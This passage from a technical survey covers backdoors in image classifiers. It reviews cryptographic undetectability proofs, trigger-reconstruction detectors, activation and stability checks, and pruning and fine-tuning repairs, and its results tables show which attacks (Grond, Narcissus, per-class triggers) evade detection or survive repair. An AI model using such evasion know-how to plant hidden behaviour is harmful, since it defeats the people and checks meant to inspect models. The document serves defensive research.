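Some backdoors are provably hard to detect for reasons unrelated to natural features. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves two such results about an attacker who supplies the trained model.

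The first result applies to any classifier. Without the attacker's secret key, no efficient algorithm can find even one input on which the backdoored model and the original give different answers. This requires only that one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse, exist, and most cryptographers believe they do. The result covers users who test the model's answers, but someone who reads the model's code may still notice something unusual.

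The second result is that no efficient algorithm can tell the backdoored network from an honestly trained one, even if the user can inspect everything, including the weights and the training data. The proof covers only certain networks with a single hidden layer of random features. It also assumes that specific mathematical problems are hard to solve and that the attacker controls the random numbers used in training.

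Neither proof depends on a trigger that looks natural, although the change to the input is small in both. They also differ from the hat argument, where unlimited computation would not help because the two sets of cat photographs are identical. In the cryptographic constructions, a difference exists, but finding it would take an infeasible amount of computation.

*Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) removes that limit on computation for some deep networks. Its honest and backdoored models have almost the same probability distribution, so even unlimited computation gives little advantage in telling them apart. The attacker again has to control the randomness, here for a fixed first layer that compresses the input. Unlike the backdoors in earlier sections, this one makes two distinct inputs produce unusually similar outputs.

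These guarantees don't cover an attacker who only contributes poisoned images. Goldwasser and colleagues think data poisoning would probably fail their stricter test, because existing defences can detect its statistical traces. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, proves a related limit for backdoors whose secret rule enters training only through the labels, including dirty-label attacks. If training on the attacker's examples teaches a network to recognise triggers, a defender with equally many labelled examples can run the same training and learn the rule too. This helps a defender who has already collected examples of the trigger, perhaps after an incident, but not someone inspecting a new training set for unknown natural triggers, who has no such examples.

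### How far the argument reaches

The argument of Khaddaj and colleagues rules out a detector guaranteed to work for every trigger and every dataset without assumptions. To apply the argument to a particular attack, someone would have to show that the defender's evidence could just as well have arisen without an attacker. Khaddaj and colleagues do not show this for the hats, and they do not report testing any detector on hat triggers.

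The natural triggers that attackers have built so far often leave other evidence, such as VSSC's false labels or INK-I's errors on ordinary high-contrast pictures. An ordinary-looking red flower in a photograph can still produce a separate cluster of activations or depend on a few unusual channels, and only experiments with detectors can show whether it does.

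## Detectors that reconstruct the trigger

Trigger inversion lets a defender look for a backdoor in a trained network without its training data. The defender searches for a change that makes the network assign clean images to one class, and treats the network as backdoored if such a change is too easy to find. Most versions need the network's weights and a few correctly labelled images, often ten per class. They can be used whether the attacker poisoned the data or supplied the model.

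An unrestricted search would find an apparent trigger in every network, even one without a backdoor, because any good classifier outputs "bird" when the whole photograph is replaced with a picture of a bird. Each method therefore has to assume something about triggers, and an attacker can look for a trigger that violates the assumption.

### How Neural Cleanse finds an outlier

Most later methods build on Neural Cleanse, which Bolun Wang, Yuanshun Yao and colleagues published in 2019. It assumes that a trigger covers only a small part of the image. In a clean network, it normally takes a large change to make pictures of every other class look like birds. A backdoor provides a shortcut, so a small patch is enough. The method has five steps:

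1. Pick a class $t$ and suppose that it is the target class.
2. Search for a mask $m$ and a pattern $p$ that send clean images to $t$. The mask's values, between 0 and 1, set how much of each pixel to replace, and the pattern supplies the new colours:

$$\min_{m,p}\;\sum_{x}\ell\big(f((1-m)\odot x+m\odot p),\,t\big)+\lambda\|m\|_1$$

3. Repeat the search for every class and record the L1 norm $s_t$ of each mask.
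4. Calculate an anomaly index for each class, which compares its distance from the median with the typical distance:

$$\text{index}_t=\frac{|s_t-\operatorname{median}(s)|}{1.4826\times\operatorname{median}_i\,|s_i-\operatorname{median}(s)|}$$

5. Flag any class whose mask is smaller than the median and whose index is above 2.

In the second step, $\odot$ multiplies the images value by value. The loss $\ell$ is low when the network assigns the altered images to $t$, and a larger weight $\lambda$ pushes the search toward smaller masks. The factor 1.4826 makes the index roughly comparable to a number of standard deviations.

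Suppose a network has ten classes, and the masks for nine of them have norms of 80, 85, 90, 95, 100, 105, 110, 115 and 120. If the tenth mask has a norm of 20, the median of all ten is 97.5 and the median distance from it is 12.5. The tenth class has an index of 77.5 / (1.4826 × 12.5) = 4.2, so Neural Cleanse flags it. If the tenth mask has a norm of 70, the index is 1.5 and the class passes. In this example, Neural Cleanse flags the tenth class only if its mask has a norm below about 60, which is almost 40% below the median.

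The test compares the ten norms with each other, so dividing them all by five would leave every index unchanged. A network with an equally small trigger for every class would therefore look as uniform as a clean one.

TABOR (2020) keeps the same kind of search but adds more penalties, for example on patterns that are scattered over the image.

### Which norm the attacker shrinks

On a 32×32 image, a mask that reproduces a 3×3 patch has an L1 norm of 9. A mask that reproduces a Blend overlay at $\alpha=0.2$ has the value 0.2 at all 1,024 pixels, so its L1 norm is about 205, larger than that of any mask in the example. Changing fewer pixels therefore makes the trigger easier for Neural Cleanse to find. Spreading a fainter change over the whole image lowers the change's L-infinity norm but raises the mask's L1 norm. No single mask and pattern can reproduce WaNet's warp, which changes each picture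 differently.

However, the search can succeed by finding any small patch that works, even if it differs from the attacker's trigger. The linear model used earlier, with weights of equal size on all 3,072 values of the image, shows how such a patch could exist. A perfectly aligned pattern with an L2 norm of 1 raises the sum by 1. Changing just 111 values by 0.5 each, in the right directions, raises it by the same amount. Those values fit into 37 pixels, and a mask with a norm of 37 would have an index of 3.3 in the example. A network that has learned to respond to a very faint pattern may also have become sensitive to a small, bold patch, even though the attacker didn't train it to respond to one.

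### Faint triggers that Neural Cleanse still flagged

Li and colleagues tested their optimised triggers against Neural Cleanse on German traffic signs. They poisoned 10% of the training data, with class 28 as the target, and compared their triggers with an ordinary square.

| Trigger | ASR | Classes flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 4×4 square | 98.50% | 28, 12, 2 |
| L2 norm of 1 | 91.92% | 28 |
| L0 norm of 16 | 95.55% | 0, 28 |
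| L-infinity norm of 0.1 | 98.57% | 11, 28 |

According to the abstract, the triggers can evade both Neural Cleanse and TABOR, but Neural Cleanse flagged the true target every time. For the faint L2 trigger, it flagged only that target, a more precise result than for the square. Li and colleagues suggest that the detector found the shortcut the backdoor had created. The reconstructed pattern resembled the real one only for the L0 trigger.

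They then evaded the detector in two ways, neither of which made the trigger smaller. First, they trained the backdoor to work only on images of class 4, with class 7 as the target. Neural Cleanse looks for a change that works on images of every other class, which this backdoor did not provide. The detector flagged two or three of the classes 0, 1 and 2 instead of class 7. The attack required poisoning either half or all of the class 4 images. A defender who rejects every flagged model would still have rejected these, although the extra classes in the table suggest that clean models might raise false alarms too.

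Second, they installed a separate trigger for each of the 43 classes. Because every class then had a shortcut, none stood out. The highest anomaly index for any class was between 1.2 and 1.8, depending on the kind of trigger, so Neural Cleanse flagged nothing. An attacker using ordinary patches could try the same approach.

### Warps and photo filters

Triggers that transform the image are harder for these detectors to handle. *Rethinking the Reverse-engineering of Trojan Triggers* (Wang, Mei and colleagues at Rutgers University, 2022) introduced a detector for them called FeatureRE. *UNICORN* (Wang, Mei and colleagues, 2023), from a largely overlapping group, introduced a second. Both papers report tests on CIFAR-10 with 20 clean networks and 20 backdoored networks for each kind of trigger. The filter used as a trigger in these tests is a photographic effect like those on Instagram. The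 two papers report identical counts for another detector, K-Arm, so they probably used the same networks.

| Detector | Patch, flagged of 20 | Filter, flagged of 20 | WaNet, flagged of 20 | Clean, flagged of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural Cleanse | 19 | 2 | 8 | 1 |
| TABOR | 20 | 5 | 3 | 3 |
| FeatureRE | 20 | 18 | 18 | 1 |
| UNICORN | 19 | 20 | 18 | 1 |

The filter changes nearly every pixel but looks like an ordinary edit, and the warp is hard to see. Both evaded the two older detectors most of the time. TABOR flagged three networks with a WaNet backdoor, but it flagged just as many clean networks, so this result is not evidence that it can detect WaNet.

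The reconstructed patterns explain why. Wang and colleagues took the best pattern Neural Cleanse could find for each network and measured how often it worked on new images. It worked 92.40% of the time for a patch backdoor and 90.75% for Blend, but 61.90% for WaNet and 55.83% for BppAttack. A small patch could therefore replace Blend's overlay, much as the linear model suggests, but it was a poor substitute for WaNet's warp or BppAttack's coarser set of colours.

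### Searching the activations instead

FeatureRE looks for the trigger's effect inside the network. Wang and colleagues studied six attacks on CIFAR-10, including BadNets and WaNet, and picked out the 3% of neurons in the last convolutional layer that mattered most to the backdoor. Most triggered images produced similar activations in those neurons, whatever else the images showed, and clean images did not. The activations of triggered images therefore lie close to a hyperplane, a flat surface on which a few coordinates are fixed and the others can vary.

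The detector searches for such a surface. It splits the network into a first part $A$, which turns an image into activations, and a second part $B$, which turns activations into a label. A separate image-to-image network $F$ plays the role of the unknown trigger. The search adjusts $F$ and a mask $m$ over the activations:

$$\min_{F,m}\;\ell\big(B((1-m)\odot A(x)+m\odot\bar a),\,t\big)$$

Here $\bar a$ is the average activation that images produce after $F$ has altered them. The search thus copies the suspected backdoor activations into clean images and checks whether they force the answer $t$. Three limits keep it from finding an arbitrary solution:

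- The altered image $F(x)$ has to stay close to the original.
- The selected activations have to be nearly the same for all altered images.
- The mask can cover at most 5% of the activations by default.

FeatureRE flags the network if the copied activations change more than 80% of answers to $t$.

Because $F$ can alter each picture differently, the trigger does not have to be a fixed patch. FeatureRE flagged 19 of 20 networks in which the trigger varied from image to image. In smaller tests, it flagged all 10 networks with SIG's faint stripes, 8 of 10 with a clean-label attack, and 4 of 5 with SSBA's hidden patterns on larger photographs.

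Xu and colleagues note that triggers people can't see may stand out more in feature space than patches do. They suggest that a small change to the image has to rely on more influential internal features to work. If so, shrinking a trigger to get past a human inspector makes it easier for a detector like FeatureRE to find.

FeatureRE still assumes that the trigger changes the image only moderately. Wang and colleagues use DFST's restyling as an example of a trigger that breaks older methods, but they did not test it. The filter is the only photographic effect they tested, and they tested no objects such as hats or harnesses.

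An attacker can also target FeatureRE's main assumption, that a backdoor's activations are separate from those of ordinary features. Wang and colleagues added a term to the training loss that ties the two together. Detection accuracy, which counts both clean and backdoored networks, fell from 98% to 65%. But the attack's benign accuracy was 87.36%, compared with 94.34% for BadNets, and its ASR fell from 99.98% to 93.67%. The researchers conclude that a backdoor without separate activations has to sacrifice benign accuracy or attack success, but one attempt with one loss term is weak evidence for such a general rule.

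### Searching for the right transformation

UNICORN keeps Neural Cleanse's mask and pattern but first converts the image into another form. Suppose a function $\phi$ translates an image into a space in which the trigger is simple, and $\phi^{-1}$ translates it back. A triggered image is then

$$T(x)=\phi^{-1}\big((1-m)\odot\phi(x)+m\odot p\big)$$

For a patch, $\phi$ leaves the image unchanged and the formula reduces to Neural Cleanse's. The defender doesn't know $\phi$ for other triggers, so UNICORN trains two neural networks to approximate $\phi$ and its inverse while searching for $m$ and $p$.

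This makes the search very flexible, so it needs more limits. Translating an image into the new space and back must return nearly the same image. The mask can cover up to about 10% of the new space, and the triggered picture must have an SSIM above 0.85 with the original. UNICORN also requires the trigger to produce activations that force the target label when the detector combines them with activations from other clean images. Without this last requirement, the search found transformations that had little to do with the backdoor. In tests on EfficientNet-B0, a compact convolutional network, reconstructed triggers worked on an average of 94.25% of images with the requirement and 64.56% without it.

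The SSIM limit assumes that a stealthy trigger changes the image little. DFST, the magnified Narcissus trigger and Blend all fell below that limit in Tajalli and colleagues' CIFAR-10 measurements, so UNICORN's search rules out faithful copies of them. Yet its reconstruction for a Blend backdoor worked on 99.74% of images, which suggests that a substitute trigger can be good enough, as with Neural Cleanse. Wang and colleagues did not report tests on DFST or Narcissus.

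UNICORN tested BppAttack, whose trigger is a coarser set of colours, and the reconstructed trigger worked on 99.33% of images on ResNet18. It worked less often on other networks. UNICORN flags a network when a reconstructed trigger works on more than 90% of images, and five of the 88 combinations of attack, network and dataset fell below that threshold, including two WaNet backdoors and one BppAttack backdoor. UNICORN takes 2.7 times as long as Neural Cleanse.

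### Three further approaches

BTI-DBF (Xu et al., 2024) first looks for a set of activations that is sufficient to classify clean images, and treats the rest as possible backdoor features. It then trains an image generator to change those suspect features as much as possible while leaving the benign ones alone. The method is faster because the defender doesn't have to repeat the whole search for every class. It assumes that benign and backdoor features are separable, but it doesn't require the trigger to be small. Xu and colleagues list WaNet among the attacks it can detect.

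BAN, from the same year and largely the same team as Grond, adds noise to the network's neurons instead of its input, and searches for noise that activates a backdoor without the trigger. It therefore makes no direct assumption about how the trigger looks, but it does assume a backdoored network reacts to such noise differently from a clean one. Xu and colleagues describe it as more effective and more efficient than earlier inversion methods.

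DeBackdoor, the method of Popovic and colleagues, works without access to the model's weights. It searches within templates of possible attacks for a trigger that changes many answers. The plain success rate stays the same until an answer changes, so the search uses a smoothed version that scores a candidate higher as it gets closer to changing one. Popovic and colleagues report almost perfect detection across the attacks they tried. The templates limit which triggers the method can find, so detecting a flower drawn differently in every picture would require a template that covers such triggers.

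No method in this family has proved reliable against every kind of trigger. Cheng, Tao and colleagues found in *BEAGLE* (2023) that an inversion method that works on one attack may fail on another. BEAGLE instead learns from a few triggered images from a known attack. It separates the trigger from the rest of the image and builds a scanner for other models with the same type of backdoor. This could help after an incident, but it cannot help a defender who has never seen a triggered image.

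### Grond

Grond is the hardest case for these detectors so far. Its trigger, UPGD, is a faint universal pattern made from features of the target class, and the attacker also controls training. Xu and colleagues trained 20 networks on CIFAR-10 at each of three poisoning rates and ran five detectors on them.

| Detector | Flagged of 20, 5% poisoned | Flagged of 20, 1% poisoned | Flagged of 20, 0.5% poisoned |
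|---|---|---|---|
| Neural Cleanse | 5 | 2 | 1 |
| TABOR | 5 | 2 | 0 |
| BTI-DBF | 3 | 5 | 3 |
| FeatureRE | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| UNICORN | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Even the few successes may be weak evidence that the detectors work. The table covers only backdoored networks, so it doesn't show how often the detectors flag clean ones. In the Rutgers tests, Neural Cleanse flagged one clean network in 20 and TABOR flagged three. The two teams used different software, but five detections in 20 backdoored networks are hard to distinguish from a false-alarm rate of three in 20.

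FeatureRE, which did well against warps and filters, found nothing against Grond. Xu and colleagues suspect that FeatureRE depends too heavily on backdoor activations being separate from benign ones, a separation that Grond largely avoids. If their explanation is right, Grond is a counterexample to the claim that a backdoor can hide its activations only by lowering benign accuracy or ASR, since it keeps both high.

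UNICORN's zero calls for more caution, because it doesn't show that UNICORN classified the Grond networks as clean. Xu and colleagues say that UNICORN has a high false-positive rate and tends to report every class as a target, even on clean networks. A detector that flags every class should have flagged the Grond networks too. Perhaps they did not count results that failed to single out one class. Their description also conflicts with UNICORN's own tests, which produced only one false alarm. Still, a search as flexible as UNICORN's might well find working triggers in clean networks, given that Tao and colleagues found at least one in every normally trained model they searched.

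BAN was not among the five detectors, but a related experiment suggests that Grond might be hard for BAN to detect too. Xu and colleagues added noise to the weights of a clean network and a Grond network. At the highest noise level, accuracy on clean images fell from 94.76% to 82.43% for the clean network and from 94.16% to 84.30% for the Grond network. If the noise had activated the backdoor, the Grond network should have misclassified more images than the clean one. The experiment did not use BAN's full procedure, so it doesn't establish whether BAN would detect Grond.

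These results don't show how much of the evasion comes from the trigger, because the detectors were tested only on the complete attack, which also modifies training. Narcissus provides indirect evidence that the trigger contributes, since it resisted trigger inversion in Zeng and colleagues' tests with ordinary training. A plausible reason is that such a trigger requires less change to the network, so the input change needed to reach the target class may not be much smaller than the change needed to reach other classes.

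### Whether removing the reconstruction removes the backdoor

A detector can correctly identify a backdoored network but reconstruct the wrong trigger. Wang and colleagues compared the activations that real and reconstructed triggers produced on EfficientNet-B0, using a similarity score that equals 1 when the activations are identical. The score was 0.88 for a patch, 0.80 for WaNet and 0.69 for BppAttack. Yet the reconstructed BppAttack trigger worked on 95.89% of images. A backdoor responds to a range of inputs, so the search may find one that differs from the attacker's trigger.

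This matters when a defender uses the reconstruction to repair the network. The usual method, called unlearning, adds the reconstructed trigger to clean images and trains the network to label them correctly. Xu and colleagues tested a BTI-DBF-based version on CIFAR-10 and measured the ASR with the attacker's original trigger.

| Attack | ASR before | ASR after unlearning |
|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 100% | 13.12% |
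| WaNet | 99.37% | 4.89% |
| BppAttack | 99.93% | 2.73% |
| DFST | 100% | 22.34% |
| Blend | 100% | 100% |
| AdvDoor | 100% | 100% |
| Narcissus | 99.64% | 98.11% |
| Grond | 98.04% | 99.00% |

Unlearning worked well against the warp and the coarser colours, and fairly well against restyling. It had no effect on the three triggers made from target-class features, or on Blend, for which Xu and colleagues used random noise as the overlay. Benign accuracy fell by about 1.5 to 5 points in every case, whether or not unlearning worked. It most likely failed because the network unlearned the generator's pattern but still responded to the attacker's. Xu and colleagues point out that the two patterns are not guaranteed to be the same.

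FeatureRE repairs a model by reversing the sign of the activations that its search has linked to the backdoor, rather than by training on a reconstructed image. In Wang and colleagues' tests on CIFAR-10, this cut the ASR from 98.98% to 0.29% for the filter and from 98.17% to 0.04% for WaNet, and benign accuracy barely changed. The repair depends on finding the right activations, so it cannot remove a backdoor that FeatureRE misses.

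Even a very low attack success rate after repair doesn't show that the backdoor is gone, because these tests use only the attacker's original trigger. Other patterns, called alternative triggers, can activate the same backdoor, and research published in March 2026 examines whether removing a recovered trigger also removes the backdoor. To find out for a particular network, the defender would have to search again after the repair, using a method that could find a different kind of trigger.

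## Detectors and repairs that ignore how the trigger looks

Defenders can use methods that don't require reconstructing the trigger or judging whether a person would notice it. These methods examine the frequencies in an image, the activations it produces, the stability of the model's predictions, or the model's weights.

### Frequencies

Yi Zeng and colleagues, who later developed Narcissus, proposed in 2021 that defenders look at an image's frequencies instead of its pixels. Most of the variation in a photograph comes from broad changes in brightness (low frequencies), and comparatively little comes from fine detail (high frequencies). A sharp-edged patch adds fine detail. Random noise adds the same average amount of variation at every frequency, so it stands out most at high frequencies. A classifier can learn to detect this extra high-frequency content without access to the attacker's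 trigger or the suspect model.

The attacker can weaken the check by keeping the trigger in the low frequencies, as LADDER and the smoothed version of Narcissus do. A convincing hat or flower should have about the same frequencies as the rest of the photograph. The check is therefore most useful against faint, noisy triggers, which people find hardest to see.

### Clusters of activations

Two methods from 2018, activation clustering and spectral signatures, inspect the training set. The defender trains a network on the suspect data and records the activations in a late layer for all images with the same label. Among the images labelled "bird", the activations for real birds reflect beaks and wings, while those for a relabelled lorry reflect its trigger.

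Activation clustering splits each class into two groups and checks whether one of them looks like a separate population, for instance because it is unusually small. Spectral signatures finds the direction $v$ in which the activations of a class vary most and scores each image by its distance from the class average along that direction:

$$s_i=\big(v\cdot(h_i-\bar h)\big)^2$$

Here $h_i$ is the list of activations for image $i$ and $\bar h$ is the average for the class. The defender removes the images with the highest scores.

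Suppose a share $r$ of the images labelled with the target class carries the trigger, and the trigger moves their activations by a distance $d$. This adds $r(1-r)d^2$ to the variance of the class's activations in the direction of the move. A dirty-label attack that poisons 5% of CIFAR-10 puts the trigger on about a third of the images labelled with the target class, which adds $0.22d^2$. Poisoning 0.3% puts it on about 3% of them and adds $0.03d^2$, roughly an eighth as much. Poisoning fewer images therefore helps the attacker, but making the trigger fainter or more natural helps only if it also reduces $d$.

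Xiangyu Qi and colleagues designed two attacks in 2023, Adap-Patch and Adap-Blend, to bring the activations of triggered and clean images closer together. Some of the triggered training images keep their correct labels, and the trigger varies between images and is weaker in training than when the attack is used. Adap-Patch uses visible patches and Adap-Blend uses a Hello Kitty overlay like the one from 2017, so neither attack tries to hide the trigger from people.

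### Predictions that are too stable

STRIP, from 2019, checks each image that reaches the deployed model. It blends the image with $N$ clean pictures and records the model's answers. A blend of a frog and a lorry should confuse the model, but if the frog carries a strong trigger, the model may keep answering "bird". STRIP measures this with the average entropy of the predictions:

$$H=-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\sum_{c}p_{n,c}\log_2 p_{n,c}$$

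where $p_{n,c}$ is the probability that the model assigns to class $c$ for blend $n$. With ten classes, $H$ is 3.32 if the model always finds every class equally likely and zero if it is always certain. STRIP flags images with an unusually low $H$.

A faint trigger could pass this test because it is fragile. If blending halves the input's contrast, it also halves the trigger's strength, and halving the strength of Chen and colleagues' faint noise overlay cut its attack success rate (ASR) to almost nothing.

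A later method, SCALE-UP, multiplies the image's pixel values by several factors and flags the image if the model's predicted label rarely changes. Another, IBD-PSC, scales up some of the model's parameters and flags images for which the model stays confident. Xu and colleagues, who designed Grond, tested both on CIFAR-10. The table gives the share of images that each method flagged.

| Attack | SCALE-UP, triggered | SCALE-UP, clean | IBD-PSC, triggered | IBD-PSC, clean |
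|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 81.93% | 32.90% | 100% | 7.90% |
| Blend | 99.32% | 38.74% | 100% | 0.90% |
| Adap-Blend | 68.72% | 18.99% | 53.95% | 11.77% |
| Grond, 5% poisoned | 24.40% | 17.69% | 0% | 10.33% |
| Grond, 1% poisoned | 18.39% | 17.96% | 0% | 5.82% |
| Grond, 0.5% poisoned | 7.05% | 16.19% | 0% | 4.82% |

SCALE-UP would be hard to use even against BadNets, because it also flagged a third of the clean images. IBD-PSC was far more precise against the two oldest attacks but caught only about half of the Adap-Blend images and none of the Grond images.

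Xu and colleagues also report the AUC, the probability that a method ranks a random triggered image as more suspicious than a random clean one. Guessing gives 0.5. For IBD-PSC against Grond, the AUC was 0.063 at 1% poisoning and 0.109 at 0.5%. Scores that low mean the model's predictions were consistently *less* stable for triggered images than for clean ones. Reversing the ranking would give AUCs of 0.937 and 0.891, so a defender who also flagged unusually unstable predictions might catch many of the triggered images. This would not help much at 5% poisoning, where the AUC was 0.57.

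### Neurons and weights

In *Defending against Backdoor Attack on Deep Neural Networks* (2019), an early example of pruning, Xu, Liu and colleagues (a separate group from Grond's designers) noticed that a small square trigger raised the peak activations in the last convolutional layer. When they removed neurons with high peak activations from a network that classified German traffic signs, the ASR fell from 81.61% to 48.42% and clean accuracy fell by 1.7 percentage points. Pruning more neurons reduced the ASR only to 42.99% and lowered accuracy by another four points.

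Later methods choose the neurons differently:

- Fine-pruning removes neurons that stay inactive on clean images, then trains the network a little further.
- Adversarial neuron pruning (ANP) adds the most harmful small noise it can find to the neurons' weights and prunes the neurons that react most.
- Reconstructive neuron pruning (RNP) makes the network unlearn clean images, then relearn them, and uses the difference to expose backdoor neurons.
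- Channel Lipschitzness pruning (CLP) calculates from the weights alone how strongly each channel could amplify a change in its input, and prunes channels far above the average for their layer. It needs no images.

Ordinary fine-tuning removes no neurons and just continues training on clean images. FT-SAM also requires the network to stay accurate when its weights change slightly:

$$\min_{\theta}\;\max_{\|\eta\|_2\le\rho}\;\sum_{(x,y)}\ell\big(f_{\theta+\eta}(x),\,y\big)$$

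The inner step searches for the weight change $\eta$, no larger than $\rho$, that increases the loss most. The outer step adjusts the weights to keep the loss low even after that change. The method is meant to shrink unusually large weights, which backdoors tend to rely on.

I-BAU alternates between finding input changes that fool the model and training it to resist them. FST pushes the repaired model's features away from those of the suspect model, assuming this separates the backdoor from ordinary features.

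### Twelve attacks and nine repairs

Xu and colleagues examined 12 existing attacks and 17 defences. The defences were the five trigger-inversion detectors discussed earlier, SCALE-UP, IBD-PSC, a method called CT that filters training data, four pruning methods and five fine-tuning methods. They tested only the nine repairs, meaning the pruning and fine-tuning methods, against all 12 attacks. Most of the repairs used 500 clean images, which is 1% of CIFAR-10's training set.

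The table gives results for ResNet18 on CIFAR-10, with a default poisoning rate of 5%. Three of the attacks have not appeared earlier in this report. IAD uses a different trigger for every image, SSDT works only on images from chosen classes, and DFBA edits the model's weights directly.

| Attack | Mean ASR after pruning | Mean ASR after fine-tuning | ASR after FT-SAM alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 33.9% | 29.8% | 2.8% |
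| Blend | 39.7% | 62.0% | 1.7% |
| WaNet | 2.6% | 1.6% | 1.0% |
| BppAttack | 7.4% | 8.1% | 1.0% |
| IAD | 0.8% | 4.5% | 2.9% |
| Turner and colleagues | 38.0% | 22.6% | 1.9% |
| DFST | 28.4% | 9.2% | 0.0% |
| SSDT | 1.5% | 1.2% | 0.6% |
| DFBA | 5.0% | 54.6% | 5.2% |
| Adap-Blend | 66.1% | 33.3% | 22.4% |
| AdvDoor | 44.6% | 57.4% | 1.2% |
| Narcissus | 84.5% | 64.2% | 24.0% |
| Grond | 91.7% | 93.4% | 80.1% |

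Each of the 12 existing attacks failed against at least one repair. Xu and colleagues count an attack as failed if its ASR falls below 60%, which is generous to the defender, since an attack that works 55% of the time is still dangerous. The defender also gets nine chances to succeed. But FT-SAM alone (last column) reduced the ASR of all 12 attacks to 24% or less, and it never lowered benign accuracy by more than three percentage points.

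The two small triggers survived repair less well than the visible patch. WaNet's ASR was lower than BadNets' after all nine repairs, and BppAttack's was lower after seven. The averages depend partly on which repairs the team chose. BadNets' ASR ranged from 1.06% after ANP to 76.02% after I-BAU, so a defender who picked one method could get a result far from the mean.

DFST's restyling, the clearest test of a natural-looking trigger here, did slightly worse than the patch after pruning and much worse after fine-tuning. Narcissus did best of the 12, perhaps because its trigger uses features that the network needs to recognise the target class. Its larger size limit, 16/255 against 8/255 for Grond's trigger, may also have helped.

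Adap-Blend makes a backdoor's activations hard to separate from those of clean inputs, but the backdoor can still be removed, more effectively by fine-tuning than by pruning. Among pruning methods, CLP left the attack success rate at 99.62%, while RNP reduced it to 1.56% but lowered benign accuracy by 14 points. Fine-tuning with FST reduced the attack success rate to 1.19% and lowered benign accuracy by less than two points.

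#### A second set of tests

Iwahana, Yamasaki and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Backdoor Removal by Reconstructing Trigger-Activated Changes in Latent Representation*, tested several of the same repairs. They poisoned 10% of the training data and gave the defender 5% of it as clean images. The table gives the ASR after each repair for the patch and two small triggers, on CIFAR-10 and German traffic signs.

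| Repair | BadNets, CIFAR-10 | WaNet, CIFAR-10 | LIRA, CIFAR-10 | BadNets, signs | WaNet, signs | LIRA, signs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-pruning | 100% | 0.79% | 0.24% | 100% | 10.79% | 7.99% |
| ANP | 2.67% | 1.48% | 99.93% | 100% | 0.00% | 25.95% |
| RNP | 6.90% | 87.78% | 90.98% | 2.96% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| FT-SAM | 2.78% | 1.28% | 0.50% | 100% | 0.01% | 0.00% |
| FST | 100% | 2.23% | 19.88% | 100% | 0.01% | 0.01% |

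The small trigger had the lower ASR in 17 of the 20 comparisons with the patch, but the three exceptions were large. On CIFAR-10, RNP removed most of the BadNets backdoor but left WaNet and LIRA working, and ANP had no effect on LIRA. CLP also broke the WaNet network on CIFAR-10. After pruning, it was only 10.23% accurate and assigned every triggered image to the target class.

The two teams got very different results for some repairs. On traffic signs, FT-SAM reduced BadNets' attack success rate to 0.48% in the tests by Xu and colleagues but left it at 100% in those by Iwahana and colleagues. Differences in the poisoning rate or the repair's settings could explain the gap. A good result in one study doesn't show that a repair will work elsewhere.

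#### Larger photographs

Xu and colleagues also tested three repairs on ImageNet200, a set of larger photographs in 200 classes, with an InceptionNeXt network.

| Attack | ASR, no repair | ASR after FT-SAM | ASR after I-BAU | ASR after CLP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 91.03% | 2.21% | 26.06% | 64.86% |
| WaNet | 99.97% | 0.66% | 47.27% | 99.78% |
| BppAttack | 92.74% | 1.05% | 3.21% | 2.34% |
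| AdvDoor | 100% | 98.90% | 61.31% | 100% |
| Narcissus | 81.28% | 83.37% | 56.19% | 86.37% |
| Grond | 94.11% | 95.05% | 87.75% | 93.83% |

AdvDoor and Narcissus both survived FT-SAM, although FT-SAM had removed AdvDoor almost completely on CIFAR-10. SSDT, whose trigger does not come from features of the target class, also kept an attack success rate of 76%.

These exceptions may be partly due to a weaker repair. With its usual settings, FT-SAM lowered benign accuracy to 46.5%, so the team shortened it to 25 passes through the data. The shorter version still removed BadNets, WaNet and BppAttack. But a defender facing AdvDoor would have had to choose between keeping the backdoor and using a model that misclassified more than half of ordinary images, unless a setting in between worked better.

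WaNet is another exception. Its ASR after CLP was 35 points higher than the patch's, and it was also higher after I-BAU. Small triggers were easier to remove in most of the CIFAR-10 and traffic-sign tests, but this is not a general rule.

### Trigger-activated change

To find out why the repairs worked, Xu and colleagues measured how strongly each neuron responds to the trigger. They used a quantity called trigger-activated change (TAC), which comes from the researchers who developed CLP:

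$$\mathrm{TAC}_k=\frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{x\in D}\big\|f_k(x)-f_k(T(x))\big\|_2$$

Here $f_k$ is the output of channel $k$, $D$ is a small set of clean images and $T$ adds the trigger. If a channel outputs a 4×4 grid of numbers and the trigger raises all 16 by 0.5, the change for that image is $0.5\sqrt{16}=2$.

A defender can't calculate TAC without knowing the trigger, but a researcher can use it to locate a backdoor. In the existing attacks, a few channels had much higher TAC values than the rest. Xu and colleagues pruned the highest-valued channels in ten of these attacks, and each time they found a cut-off that removed the backdoor and kept benign accuracy high. When they tried this with Grond, benign accuracy fell too, so even someone who knew the trigger could not use this method to remove the backdoor without harming the model.

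#### Does a fainter trigger need stronger features?

Xu and colleagues conjecture that a smaller change to the image needs more influential internal features, which would also explain why small triggers are often easy to remove. Iwahana and colleagues assume nearly the opposite, that a small change to the image produces a small change in the activations.

A simplified calculation shows how both could be partly right. Suppose the target class's score trails the highest score by $\gamma$ on a typical image. The trigger has to close that gap. If the network raises the target's relative score by $a$ for each unit of the trigger's L2 norm, the attack works when

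$$a\,\|\delta\|_2\ge\gamma,\qquad\text{or}\qquad a\ge\frac{\gamma}{\|\delta\|_2}$$

Halving a trigger's norm doubles the amplification $a$ that the network must provide to change the score by the same amount. On CIFAR-10, the measured norms are 2.84 for BadNets and 0.525 for BppAttack, so BppAttack would need 5.4 times as much amplification as BadNets. Because the total change in the score can stay the same, a faint trigger need not have a higher TAC in the last layers. A method like CLP, which looks for channels with high amplification, might find the backdoor even if its TAC were ordinary.

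Iwahana and colleagues provide some indirect evidence. Their own repair searches for the smallest shift $s$ in the last layer's activations that would send every clean image to class $k$:

$$\min_{s}\;\tfrac12\|s\|_2^2\quad\text{such that}\quad (w_k-w_j)\cdot(h_i+s)\ge0\;\text{ for every image }i\text{ and class }j\ne k$$

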